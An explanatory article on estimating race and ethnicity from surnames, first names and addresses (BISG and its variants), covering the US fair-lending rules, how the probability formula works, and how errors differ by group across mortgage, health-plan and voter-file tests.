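# Inferring Race and Ethnicity from Names and Addresses: Error Patterns in Statistical Methods and Language Models

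## What does it mean to infer someone's race from a proxy, and why is it done?

Inferring race from a proxy means estimating a person's racial or ethnic group from other recorded information, usually their surname and home address. Filling in missing data with such estimates is called imputation. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census statistics on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. Lenders, financial regulators, health researchers and political scientists use it mostly to find out whether one group fares worse than another when their records don't include race.

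### Why the data are missing

Lenders often lack data on applicants' race because the law restricts collecting it. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, colour, religion and national origin in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, also bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, with a few exceptions listed in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. For example, a lender testing its own compliance may ask if it tells applicants that they need not answer. But most companies that make car loans or student loans, or issue credit cards, do not have the information.

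Keeping an applicant's race from a lender is presumably meant to stop the lender from acting on it. This works only partly, since a car dealer arranging a loan can see the customer, and it also prevents anyone from comparing approvals or interest rates by race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, point out that this hampers the lender's own compliance staff as much as it hampers regulators.

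Regulators nonetheless used proxies for years to examine these loans for racial discrimination. Much of that work rested on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2026, however, the CFPB concluded in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives July 21 as the effective date and notes that the Bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press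 release from one of the groups representing them. The rule changes provisions on disparate impact, the discouraging of applicants and special lending programmes, but it keeps the general ban on asking about race, so anyone who wants to check non-mortgage loans for a racial gap still has to estimate borrowers' race.

Mortgages are the big exception. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for race and ethnicity when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. If the applicant refuses, the lender must note the applicant's race, as far as possible, "on the basis of visual observation or surname", so the regulation itself includes a small proxy method. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally requires the lenders it covers to report the data.

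A mortgage file holds a name, an address and a race, so it can be used to test how accurate a proxy is. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* assesses the Bureau's own proxy on mortgage applicants whose race was on record. Such tests call for a little caution because some of the recorded races may be a loan officer's guess from the surname, and a test that includes them partly compares one surname guess with another. Mortgage applicants are also not a random sample of people who borrow to buy a used car, so an error rate from the first group may not hold for the second. Researchers also rely heavily on voter files, the lists of registered voters that states keep, because several southern states record voters' self-reported race.

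Small-business loans are due to become another exception. Lenders covered by the rule must start collecting the data on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

Health plans also lack race and ethnicity data for most of their enrollees. Kallus and his co-authors write that this is because collecting the data is expensive and because people hesitate to provide it for fear of discrimination. Their source dates from 2011, so it is better evidence of why the health sector adopted proxies than of what plans' records contain today.

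### What the estimate is an estimate of

The usual target is self-reported race, the category a person would choose on a form, which is distinct from ancestry and appearance. For example, if a man with one Korean grandparent and a Korean surname ticks "White", labeling him Asian counts as an error.

Self-reported race is a sensible benchmark, but it fits some purposes better than others. A prejudiced loan officer reacts to an applicant's face, accent or name without knowing what race the applicant would report. Perceived race might therefore be the better target for studying that kind of discrimination. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites work on loan approvals that took its benchmark from images. Most of the literature uses self-reported race, largely because that is what the forms contain.

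The benchmark also depends on the form. A mortgage lender may offer a short set of categories (Hispanic or not, and then five races) or a much longer one with subcategories, and may switch between them from one application to the next. Both let applicants tick more than one race. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), the political scientist Noah Dasanaike instructed language models to choose only one category for US voters: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. A woman who considers herself both Black and Hispanic can report both on the mortgage form, but has to choose one from a single-answer list, and a method that guesses "Black" will be right or wrong depending on which she chooses.

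The categories vary even more across historical periods and countries. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) extends BISG to groups without good name statistics. It tests the method on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese residents as separate groups, and on Lebanon's voter registry, where the category is religious sect. A figure such as "80% accurate" always refers to one particular list of categories.

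### Surname alone, area alone

Before BISG, people generally used one proxy at a time. When the proxy was surname, they used lists. For example, anyone whose surname was on a list of Spanish surnames counted as Hispanic, and everyone else counted as not Hispanic. Chasalow and colleagues mention similar lists for American Jews (1983), Asian Americans (2000), and South Asian and Chinese patients in health records (2010).

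A yes-or-no list misses every member of the group with an unlisted name and includes outsiders who have a listed one. The standard example is "Lee," which belongs on any list of common Asian surnames, yet most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black because the state has so few Asian voters.

The area-based method ignores the name. Its crudest form assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood, so in a census tract that is 80% White, every Black resident is classified as White. A less crude form treats the tract's percentages as probabilities, giving each resident an 80% chance of being White. This keeps the tract's totals right, but next-door neighbours named Nguyen and O'Brien still get the same estimate.

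Surnames and neighbourhoods are weak proxies for different groups. The CFPB's archived post *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes lenders using surnames to estimate whether a borrower is Hispanic or Asian, and neighbourhood to estimate whether a borrower is African American. The split makes sense because many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, while Black and White Americans share many surnames. The Bureau's own method combined the two proxies, and the Bureau cited research that found the combination more accurate than either alone.

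### How to count the errors

"More accurate" can mean several things here, and the differences matter a good deal. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and some method gives each person a label. The numbers are invented:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Truly B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The method classifies 880 + 50 = 930 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 93%. However, it identifies only 50 of the 100 people in group B. The share of a group's members that a method identifies correctly is its **recall** for that group, which here is 50% for B and 98% for A. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the results for A because A is much larger. A method that labelled all 1,000 people A would still be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero for B.

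**Precision** is the share of people given a label who actually belong to that group. Of the 70 people whom the method labels B, 50 really are B, so precision for B is 71%. This matters to someone who uses the labels to send letters to members of B, because 29% of the letters would go to the wrong people.

Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of people in the test, even when the method and its recall for each group stay the same. Researchers often use a balanced sample, with equal numbers from each group. If the invented method is tested on 500 As and 500 Bs, with the same recall for each group as before, its overall accuracy drops from 93% to 74%, while its precision for B rises from 71% to 96%. An accuracy figure from a balanced sample is therefore not comparable with one from a whole population, so it is worth checking which kind a paper reports.

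All of this assumes **hard classification**, in which each person gets one label, either for the most probable group or for any group whose probability passes some threshold. But methods like BISG produce probabilities first, and one can keep them instead of converting them to labels. Suppose the method gives each of the 70 people in the right-hand column a 71% chance of being B, and each of the other 930 a 5.4% chance. These probabilities have good **calibration**, meaning that they match the actual frequencies, because 71% of the 70 people and 5.4% of the 930 are B.

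**Probability weighting** counts each person fractionally in both groups. The 70 likely Bs add about 50 people to B's total and the 930 unlikely ones add about another 50, for a total of about 100, the true number. Hard classification counts 70, and with a stricter threshold of 80% it would count none, because nobody's chance of being B is that high.

The same thing happens with real data. Chasalow and colleagues ran BISG on Florida's voter file and compared its output with voters' self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

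A method can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to tell people apart. Suppose it gave all 1,000 people in the invented town a 10% chance of being B. The total would be exactly 100, as it should be, but using those weights to compare the incomes of A and B would give identical averages, whatever the truth was. Good overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Xin and colleagues warn that BISG's seemingly high accuracy may lead people to trust analyses based on it, even though those analyses can still be well off.

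### Gaps, labels and decisions

How much any of these errors matters depends on what someone does with the estimate, and it helps to keep three uses apart.

The most common reason is to measure a gap across a population, for example whether Black borrowers pay more for car loans than White borrowers with similar credit. This doesn't require knowing any particular borrower's race, so individual guesses can be poor as long as the probabilities are calibrated and the errors are not related to the outcome under study. The second condition is demanding, and much of the technical debate over BISG is about whether it holds.

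Labelling individuals is more demanding. A survey team that wants to interview Asian Americans may pull likely names from a larger list. If precision is low, the team wastes calls on people outside the group. Low recall is a less obvious problem, since the people missed have less distinctive names and may differ from the rest of the group in the ways the survey is asking about. Probability weighting doesn't help here, because the team must decide whether to call each person.

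The last use is treating an individual differently because of the guess, for example by offering a worse price. An error then affects that person directly and isn't offset by errors about other people. Regulation B generally forbids a creditor to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), which is written for bank examiners. A lender who priced loans on a guess about race would be considering race whether or not the guess was correct. Under the mortgage rules, the same lender must record an applicant's race so that others can monitor its lending, but must ignore that record when it decides on the loan.

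The old surname lists also worked without an address, but only for the names on them. Later software learned to classify names from examples already labelled by race or ethnicity. Language models can now make the same guess from a name alone, with no list and no training for the task. When Dasanaike gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash only the full names of Florida voters, in a sample balanced across four groups, its guess matched the voter's self-reported category 82.8% of the time. BISG cannot produce an estimate from a name alone because it also requires the person's place of residence.

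## How are a surname and an address turned into a probability?

BISG came out of health research. *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity* (2006) reviewed the surname and area methods as separate tools for health plans. In *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities Where Administrative Records*, Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2008) combined the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. They tested the combined method on 1,973,362 enrollees of a national health plan who had reported their race.

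The Bayesian estimates of individuals' race were 74% more efficient than estimates from the address alone, meaning roughly that they carried that much more information. A simpler, non-Bayesian way of combining surname and address was also better than the address alone at estimating individuals' race, but it was worse at estimating each group's share of the membership.

In 2009 the same group published a version called BISG, which used the Census Bureau's new surname table. The CFPB based its proxy on that paper. Some later papers credit the method to Imai and Khanna (2016), whose *Improving Ecological Inference by Predicting Individual Ethnicity from Voter Registration Records* adapted it for voter files. Political scientists had been using election totals and the racial make-up of districts to infer how each racial group voted, and Imai and Khanna wanted to work from individual voters instead.

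### The two tables

BISG needs one table of surnames and one of places. The surname table comes from the US census. It lists every surname shared by at least 100 people and gives the percentage of people with that name in each racial or ethnic group. The CFPB's 2014 account of its method uses six groups: Hispanic and, among non-Hispanic people, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. In the surname table, 73% of people named Smith are White and 22% are Black.

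The 2000 census produced the first surname table based on full census results. The 1990 tables came from a follow-up survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026). The 2000 table listed 151,671 surnames, covering about 90% of the population. The newest table, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), lists 156,621 surnames.

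Before looking a surname up in the table, the CFPB strips out special characters and titles such as "Jr", and splits double surnames. It looks up the first half of a double surname and tries the second half only if the first isn't listed. So a Ms Garcia-Smith gets the percentages for Garcia (91% Hispanic), while a Ms Smith-Garcia gets those for Smith (under 2% Hispanic). Imai and Khanna used a blunter rule for Hispanic voters, setting the probability of being Hispanic to 100% for any surname on the Census Bureau's list of Spanish surnames.

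Geocoding converts the address into a point on the map and finds the census area that contains it. The census reports how many people of each group live there. The CFPB counts only adults, and it redistributes people who answered "Some Other Race" because the surname table has no such category. It then calculates the share of each group's national adult population that lives in the area.

The two tables can date from different years. The CFPB's published code has used neighbourhood data from the 2020 census since April 2024, but its surname list dates from 2010, with about 5,000 names added from the 2000 list.

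### Combining them

The formula is:

P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) × P(g|r) ÷ [the sum, over every group r′, of P(r′|s) × P(g|r′)]

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname, g is a geographic area, and the vertical bar means "given".

- **P(r|s)** is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, from the surname table. Statisticians call it the prior, the estimate before one looks at the address.
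- **P(g|r)** is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, from the census counts.
- **The sum** adds up the same product for all the groups, so that the final probabilities total 100%.
- **P(r|s,g)** is the result, or posterior: the probability that a person with this surname in this area belongs to the group.

P(g|r) is the share of the group that lives in the area. It is easy to misread as the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. Multiplying the surname probability by that second share, though it looks more natural, would count the national population mix twice.

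In a country that is 12% Black and 88% White, a person has a surname whose bearers are 12% Black and lives in a neighbourhood that is also 12% Black. Both figures match the national average, so the probability that this person is Black should be 12%. Multiplying 12% by 12% and 88% by 88%, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 1.8% instead. The correct formula multiplies each surname percentage by the fraction of that group's national population that lives in the neighbourhood. That fraction is the same for both groups here, so the probability stays at 12%.

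An equivalent formula does use the area's racial make-up. In *Addressing census data problems in race imputation via fully Bayesian Improved Surname*, Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022) multiply that make-up by P(s|r), the share of each group that has the surname. The two formulas give the same answer if their tables describe the same population.

In an invented example, a country has two groups, and 45% of people with a certain surname are Black and 55% are White. Area 1 holds 0.010% of the country's Black residents and 0.002% of its White residents. Area 2 holds 0.002% of the Black residents and 0.010% of the White residents.

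| | Black | White | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 0.45 × 0.010 = 0.0045 | 0.55 × 0.002 = 0.0011 | 0.0045 ÷ 0.0056 = 80% |
| Area 2 | 0.45 × 0.002 = 0.0009 | 0.55 × 0.010 = 0.0055 | 0.0009 ÷ 0.0064 = 14% |

When a person moves from area 1 to area 2, hard classification changes their label from Black to White, while probability weighting reduces their count from 0.80 of a Black resident to 0.14.

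This can happen even if area 1 isn't mostly Black. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, area 1 contains 4,000 of each. A 45% Black surname and a half-Black area combine to give 80% because only one person in six in this country is Black. Both figures are well above that average, so each is separate evidence that the person is Black.

The address matters less when most people with a surname belong to one group. Based on surname alone, someone named Garcia has a 91% probability of being Hispanic. If they live in an area where Hispanic people are five times as likely to live as non-Hispanic people, the probability rises to 98%. If Hispanic people are instead one-fifth as likely to live there, it falls to 67%, but Hispanic is still the most likely label.

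The CFPB works through a real example with all six groups, using a whole state as the area for simplicity. California has about 12% of the country's adults, but nearly 28% of its Hispanic adults and only 6% of its Black adults. Learning that someone named Smith lives in California therefore raises the probability that they are Hispanic from 1.6% to 5.4% and lowers the probability that they are Black from 22.2% to 16.6%. The probability that they are White changes little, from 73.4% to 72.0%.

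### What the formula assumes

Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule calls for P(g|r,s), the share of the group's members *with this surname* who live in the area. The census doesn't publish a table of race by surname by place, so BISG uses the figure for the whole group. This is correct only if

P(g|r,s) = P(g|r)

for every surname, group and area. The name for this is conditional independence: once you know a person's race, the surname tells you nothing more about where they live.

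The assumption requires Hispanic people named Garcia to be spread across the country in the same way as other Hispanic people. Surnames can still be spread unevenly, so Garcias can cluster where Hispanic people cluster. In the CFPB's example, the assumption would fail if Black people named Jones favoured a neighbourhood more than Black people in general do, and more than people named Jones in general do.

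Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, write BISG as an estimate of the number of people with each combination of surname, location and race, which makes its assumption easier to see. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of all Asian Americans were named Kim. In a county with 10,000 Asian residents, BISG would in effect assume 100 Asian Kims, whether those residents were mostly Korean or mostly Chinese. But Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. The assumption is therefore false in at least some places, and several later methods try to relax it.

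### Adding the first name

Voicu (2018), in *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification*, extended BISG to first names, and the result is usually called BIFSG. It multiplies in one more term, P(f|r), the share of a group's members who have the first name f:

P(r|s,f,g) = P(r|s) × P(f|r) × P(g|r) ÷ [the same product summed over every group]

The first-name term is most useful for Black people, whose first names are often more distinctive than their surnames (*Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, 2023). Suppose the person in area 2, whose probability of being Black was 14%, has a first name shared by 0.30% of Black people and 0.03% of White people. The Black product becomes 0.0009 × 0.30 and the White product 0.0055 × 0.03. The probability of being Black rises to 62%, which reverses the label that the address produced.

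BIFSG requires a second independence condition, which Xin and colleagues state as P(f|r,s,g) = P(f|r). Within a racial group, the first name must be unrelated to both the surname and the place of residence. Neither part of this condition is very plausible. For example, a non-Hispanic White woman named Garcia is probably more likely than other White women to be called Maria. BIFSG treats "Maria" and "Garcia" as separate evidence that she is Hispanic, although the evidence partly overlaps, so it is likely to overestimate the probability that she is Hispanic.

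The popularity of some first names within a group also varies by region. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their tables of first, middle and last names, which come from the voter files of six southern states. As a partial test, they classified each state's voters with tables that excluded that state, and adding first and middle names still improved accuracy. This is decent evidence that the tables work across southern states, but weaker evidence that they work in a state like Oregon.

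Researchers had to build such tables themselves because the U.S. Census Bureau published no data on first names between 1990 and 2026. Its *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) now breaks first names down by race and Hispanic origin. It covers 53,615 first names, fewer than the 136,000 in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, but it describes the whole country, while the larger set comes from the voter files of six southern states. The census release doesn't include combinations of first and last names, such as how often Maria goes with Garcia, so anyone who uses it for BIFSG still has to assume that first names and surnames are independent within each racial or ethnic group.

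### Surnames missing from the table

About one person in ten has a surname too rare for the table, and the CFPB leaves these people out. When it tested its method on 216,798 mortgage applications, it dropped 12% of them, nearly all because the surname didn't match and only 66 because of the address.

The people dropped probably differ from those who remain, so dropping them probably skews the results. In the six southern voter files, Imai and colleagues found no match for 14% of Asian voters, 7% of White voters, 4% of Hispanic voters and 3% of Black voters. Groups differ in how widely their members share surnames, which partly explains these gaps. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), while the ten most common among White people cover 4.4%.

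The alternative is to keep these people and give them a default prior. Elliott's group used the racial make-up of everyone whose surname was not on the list, which they estimated by comparing the list with the national population. A widely used BISG software package, wru, instead defaults to the racial make-up of the whole country. The surname then contributes nothing, and the formula returns the make-up of the person's neighbourhood. It therefore rates an Asian voter with a rare surname in a mostly White neighbourhood as probably White.

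Predictions are much less accurate for minority voters whose surnames aren't matched. Imai and colleagues gave each voter the most probable label and compared recall for voters with matched and unmatched surnames. Recall was about 60% for Asian voters with matched surnames and 15% for those without. It fell from 82% to 35% for Hispanic voters and from 65% to 36% for Black voters. For White voters it was about 94% in both groups, because the default used for unmatched surnames already leans towards White.

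### Which area to use

"Area" in the formula can mean a county, a ZIP code, a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people), a block group within the tract, or a single block. The choice can change the answer for someone who hasn't moved at all. Take the 45% Black surname again and a person who lives in a mostly Black pocket of a mostly White county. The shares are invented:

| Area used | Share of all Black residents | Share of all White residents | Probability of being Black |
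|---|---|---|---|
| County | 0.1% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Tract | 0.004% | 0.002% | 62% |
| Block group | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 89% |

At county level the address adds nothing and the most likely label is White. At the two smaller levels it is Black.

Smaller areas usually give better estimates, but they require a precise address. When the CFPB can place an address at an exact building, it uses figures for the block group, or for the tract if the census counted nobody in the block group. If it can find only the street or ZIP code, it uses figures for the ZIP code. It drops anyone it can't place even by ZIP code. A mistyped house number can therefore give two neighbours with the same surname different probabilities.

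How much the size of the area matters depends on the racial or ethnic group. Clark, Curiel and Steelman (2022), in *Minmaxing of Bayesian Improved Surname and Geography Level Ups in Predicting Race*, ran BISG on Georgia's voter file with several sizes of area and compared the estimates with voters' recorded race. ZIP codes were an acceptable substitute for blocks for identifying White and Black voters, but blocks were clearly better for Asian and Hispanic voters. ZIP codes are already part of the address, so a researcher who uses them loses fewer people to failed geocoding.

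In a very small area, the census may have counted nobody from a person's group. P(g|r) is then zero, which makes the final probability for that group zero whatever the surname. Imai and colleagues give the example of someone named Gutiérrez who lives on a block with no recorded Hispanic residents. BISG assigns that person a zero probability of being Hispanic.

Just under a million voters in the six southern states, or 2.8%, lived on a block where the 2010 census had recorded no one of their race. The share was below 1% among White voters but 20% among Asian voters, and 31% among Asian voters in South Carolina. Many had presumably moved in since 2010, as the voter files date from 2020 and 2021. Even so, block-level data worked best for Asian voters in Georgia, probably because the extra detail helps Asian voters on other blocks by more than the zero counts hurt.

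Newer data won't remove the problem entirely. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* explains that the Census Bureau raises or lowers its published statistics by small random amounts to protect people's privacy. An error of one or two people hardly affects a county's figures but matters a great deal on a block with three Asian residents.

Imai and colleagues address the problem by treating the census count as an imperfect measurement. Their version, fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG), adds one person to every group's count on every block, plus the number of other people in the data file whom the method has provisionally assigned to that group on that block.

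Suppose the census recorded 60 residents on a block, none of them Hispanic. Adding one person to each of the five groups makes the total 65 and the Hispanic share 1 in 65. If a surname is 100 times as common among Hispanic people as in any other group, the probability that a resident with that name is Hispanic rises from zero to 61%, before the second adjustment. On the southern voter files, using census surnames only, fBISG cut the share of mislabeled voters from 16.7% to about 13% and raised recall for Asian voters from 50% to 60%.

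## How accurate are the estimates, and for which groups do they fail?

BISG labels most people correctly in most tests, partly because most of the people in those tests are White. It is much less accurate for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and it almost never correctly identifies multiracial or American Indian people.

The CFPB's 2014 test shows this especially clearly because the Bureau published raw counts as well as summary scores. It ran BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and compared the results with the race on each application. It had already dropped the 12% that it couldn't match to its tables, so the figures slightly overstate BISG's accuracy. The percentages below are calculated from the Bureau's counts. An applicant gets a group's label if the probability for that group is at least 50% or, in the last two columns, at least 80%.

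| Reported group | Applicants | Recall (50%) | Precision (50%) | Recall (80%) | Precision (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 96% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| Black | 11,871 | 60% | 73% | 39% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 79% | 80% | 65% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 82% | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 0.4% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 1% | 14% | 0.4% | 17% |

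At the 50% threshold, 91% of all applicants get the right label, but only 60% of Black applicants do. At the 80% threshold, overall accuracy falls to 82.8%, about the same as the 82.9% that would come from labelling every applicant White. This comparison is slightly unfair because the stricter threshold leaves 14% of applicants with no label rather than a wrong one. Still, 83% accuracy in this pool is not evidence that a method works.

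The Bureau adds up probabilities instead of assigning labels, but its totals were also inaccurate. It estimated that 7.5% of applicants were Black, when the reported share was 6.2%. This is probably because BISG's tables describe the whole population. About 12% of American adults were Black in 2010, but only 6% of mortgage applicants were. So the probabilities were too high. Among applicants given a 40% to 50% chance of being Black, only 33% were. An analyst who knows the racial mix of applicants can correct for this, but nobody knows that mix for car loans.

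### Why the same method can look good or bad

Papers on BISG often report the area under the curve (AUC), also called AUROC or the concordance statistic. This is the chance that BISG assigns a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the mortgage test, BISG scored 0.95 for Black applicants, but only 39% of them met the 80% threshold.

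Both figures are correct. AUC depends only on the order in which a method ranks people. Halving every applicant's probability of being Black would leave the AUC at 0.95, but it would also halve the estimated number of Black applicants and put everyone below the 80% threshold. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated. A high AUC is also fairly easy to get when the group is small, because most of the comparisons are with White people in mostly White areas.

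*Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 as evidence of high predictive accuracy, then gives each borrower the single most probable label. Recall and precision for each group would show how many of those labels are wrong, which concordance statistics don't measure.

A low false positive rate can be similarly misleading. At the 80% threshold, BISG wrongly labelled 1,084 applicants in the mortgage test as Hispanic. They were 0.6% of the 179,362 non-Hispanic applicants, which is the false positive rate, but 13% of everyone labelled Hispanic. The false positive rate is so low mainly because the test included so many non-Hispanic applicants.

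Health researchers tend to report specificity, the share of non-members whom a method correctly leaves out, which has the same weakness. In a study of 191,494 members of Kaiser Permanente Georgia, a health plan, researchers compared BISG with the race that members had reported. They tried a range of cutoffs above 50% and found that the best balance between recall and specificity lay between 50% and 57% for the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander groups. The results for those four groups were:

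| Measure | Lowest to highest group |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (another name for recall) | 64.4% to 81.4% |
| Specificity | 80.8% to 99.7% |
| Positive predictive value (another name for precision) | 75.0% to 91.6% |
| Negative predictive value (share of people without the label who do not belong) | 79.4% to 98.0% |

Recall was no higher than 81.4% for any group, so it was lower for White members than for White mortgage applicants, whose recall at the 50% threshold was 96%. A more mixed population probably explains much of the difference, because a White person named Johnson is harder to identify in a neighbourhood where many of the Johnsons are Black. Estimates were more accurate for men than for women, and more accurate for members aged 65 or over than for younger members.

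### Voter files and machine learning

*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) compares BISG with several machine-learning classifiers in a much larger test, using the self-reported race of about 26 million voters in Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and part of California. The classifiers range from plain regression to random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each classifier learned from voters in three of the states and then made predictions for the fourth. This is the right way to test them, because people need a proxy in places where voters' race is not on record.

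Given the same surname and census block data, neither BISG nor the classifiers were consistently better, but when both also used first and middle names, the classifiers had a higher AUC than BISG in every state and for every named group. For Asian voters in Florida, the AUC was 0.81 for BISG and 0.92 for plain regression. The corresponding figures were 0.88 and 0.95 for Hispanic voters in North Carolina, and 0.90 and 0.91 for White voters in Georgia.

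The improvement probably came from learning how much weight to give each piece of evidence, since BISG with first names counts overlapping evidence more than once. The sophistication of the models doesn't explain it, because the classifiers all scored about the same.

The classifiers did worse than BISG, however, at estimating the Asian share of California census tracts. Asian voters made up only 1% to 2% of the electorate in the three southern states, but 16% of the California sample, so classifiers trained in the South predicted "Asian" too rarely in California. Even with the extra names, they understated the Asian share of the average tract there by 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for BISG.

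BISG's errors also changed direction from state to state. With surname and block as inputs, it overstated the White share of the average tract by 8.6 percentage points in Georgia, 7.0 in California and 2.3 in North Carolina, but understated it by 1.3 in Florida. It also understated the White share of the CFPB's mortgage applicants. So analysts can't apply one standard correction everywhere, and a good result in Florida, where political scientists first tested the method, is weak evidence about California.

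Some of the Georgia error probably comes from the registration form, on which over 11% of the voters had chosen "Other". BISG understated that category by 8.5 points, almost exactly as much as it overstated the White share. Every method in the comparison predicted "Other" poorly, with AUCs mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 and in places barely better than chance.

Even within Florida, whether BISG appears to undercount or overcount Hispanic people depends on how one measures it. Greengard and Gelman's *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reports that BISG undercounted Hispanic people in 88% of the state's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. In the four-state comparison, however, BISG slightly overstated the Hispanic share of the average Florida tract. These results can both be true because the first figure gives a small rural county the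 same weight as Miami-Dade, and the two tests also used different methods.

### Hispanic, Asian, Black and White people

The CFPB also tested surname and neighbourhood separately. The figures below are correlations between the estimated probability and reported race, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
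| Surname only | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| BISG | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

For Hispanic and Asian applicants, adding the address to the surname improves the estimate little. For Black applicants, the surname is a weak predictor, and using both is much more accurate than using either alone. *Estimating Missing Race and Ethnicity Data with Surname and Geolocation* (Tessin, 2022), a presentation by a statistician at the US Government Accountability Office, gives percentages from the 2010 surname table that help explain the difference. In that table, 98% of people named Zhou are Asian or Pacific Islander, while people named Williams are 48% Black and 46% White, and people named Johnson are 35% Black and 59% White.

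For someone named Williams, the predicted race or ethnicity depends mostly on the address. The errors are therefore tied to where people can afford to live, as Argyle and Barber (2024) found in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*.

A distinctive surname helps predict race or ethnicity only if it is in the surname table. Americans have 7.8 million surnames, according to The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S*. The 2020 table lists about 2% of them, which is enough to cover most people. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, looked up two million voters from Florida and North Carolina in that table and found no entry for 12%. Hispanic voters made up 10% of the voters found in the table but 31% of those missing from it.

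The paper attributes this to names that are common in immigrant communities but rare nationally. Double surnames probably contribute too, because the paper's examples of unlisted names include Martinez-Vega and Reyes-Vidales. Looking up one half at a time, as the CFPB does, would have found Martinez and Reyes.

Dasanaike and Imai estimate race for unlisted surnames using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces from text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They trained a small neural network to predict race from these numbers, so the estimate for an unlisted surname is based on names that resemble it. Their best version takes the whole name as a single input and was trained on voters in four other southern states. Among unmatched voters in North Carolina, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0, and in its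 Asian share from 6.2 to 2.8. In Florida the Hispanic error fell only from 8.1 to 5.3, probably because the four training states have far fewer Hispanic voters. Across all voters the gains were small, because most people's surnames are already in the table.

### American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people

In the mortgage test, the 50% threshold correctly identified 3 of 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants and 3 of 741 multiracial ones. BISG's AUC was 0.68 for each group. Some researchers therefore leave these groups out of their results, as in *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, a study of claims in Washington State. This is honest, but the results then don't show how these workers fared.

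Native Americans are hard to identify because many have the same surnames as everyone else and most live among people of other races. In the CFPB's figures, for example, only 0.85% of people named Smith are American Indian or Alaska Native. In a hypothetical area with 1,000 adults, all either Native or White, BISG's formula would give a resident named Smith a 91% chance of being Native if 900 of the adults were Native, but about a 2% chance if 20 were. BISG could therefore work reasonably well on a reservation and miss nearly every Native person in a city. A mortgage sample with 248 Native applicants is too small to test this.

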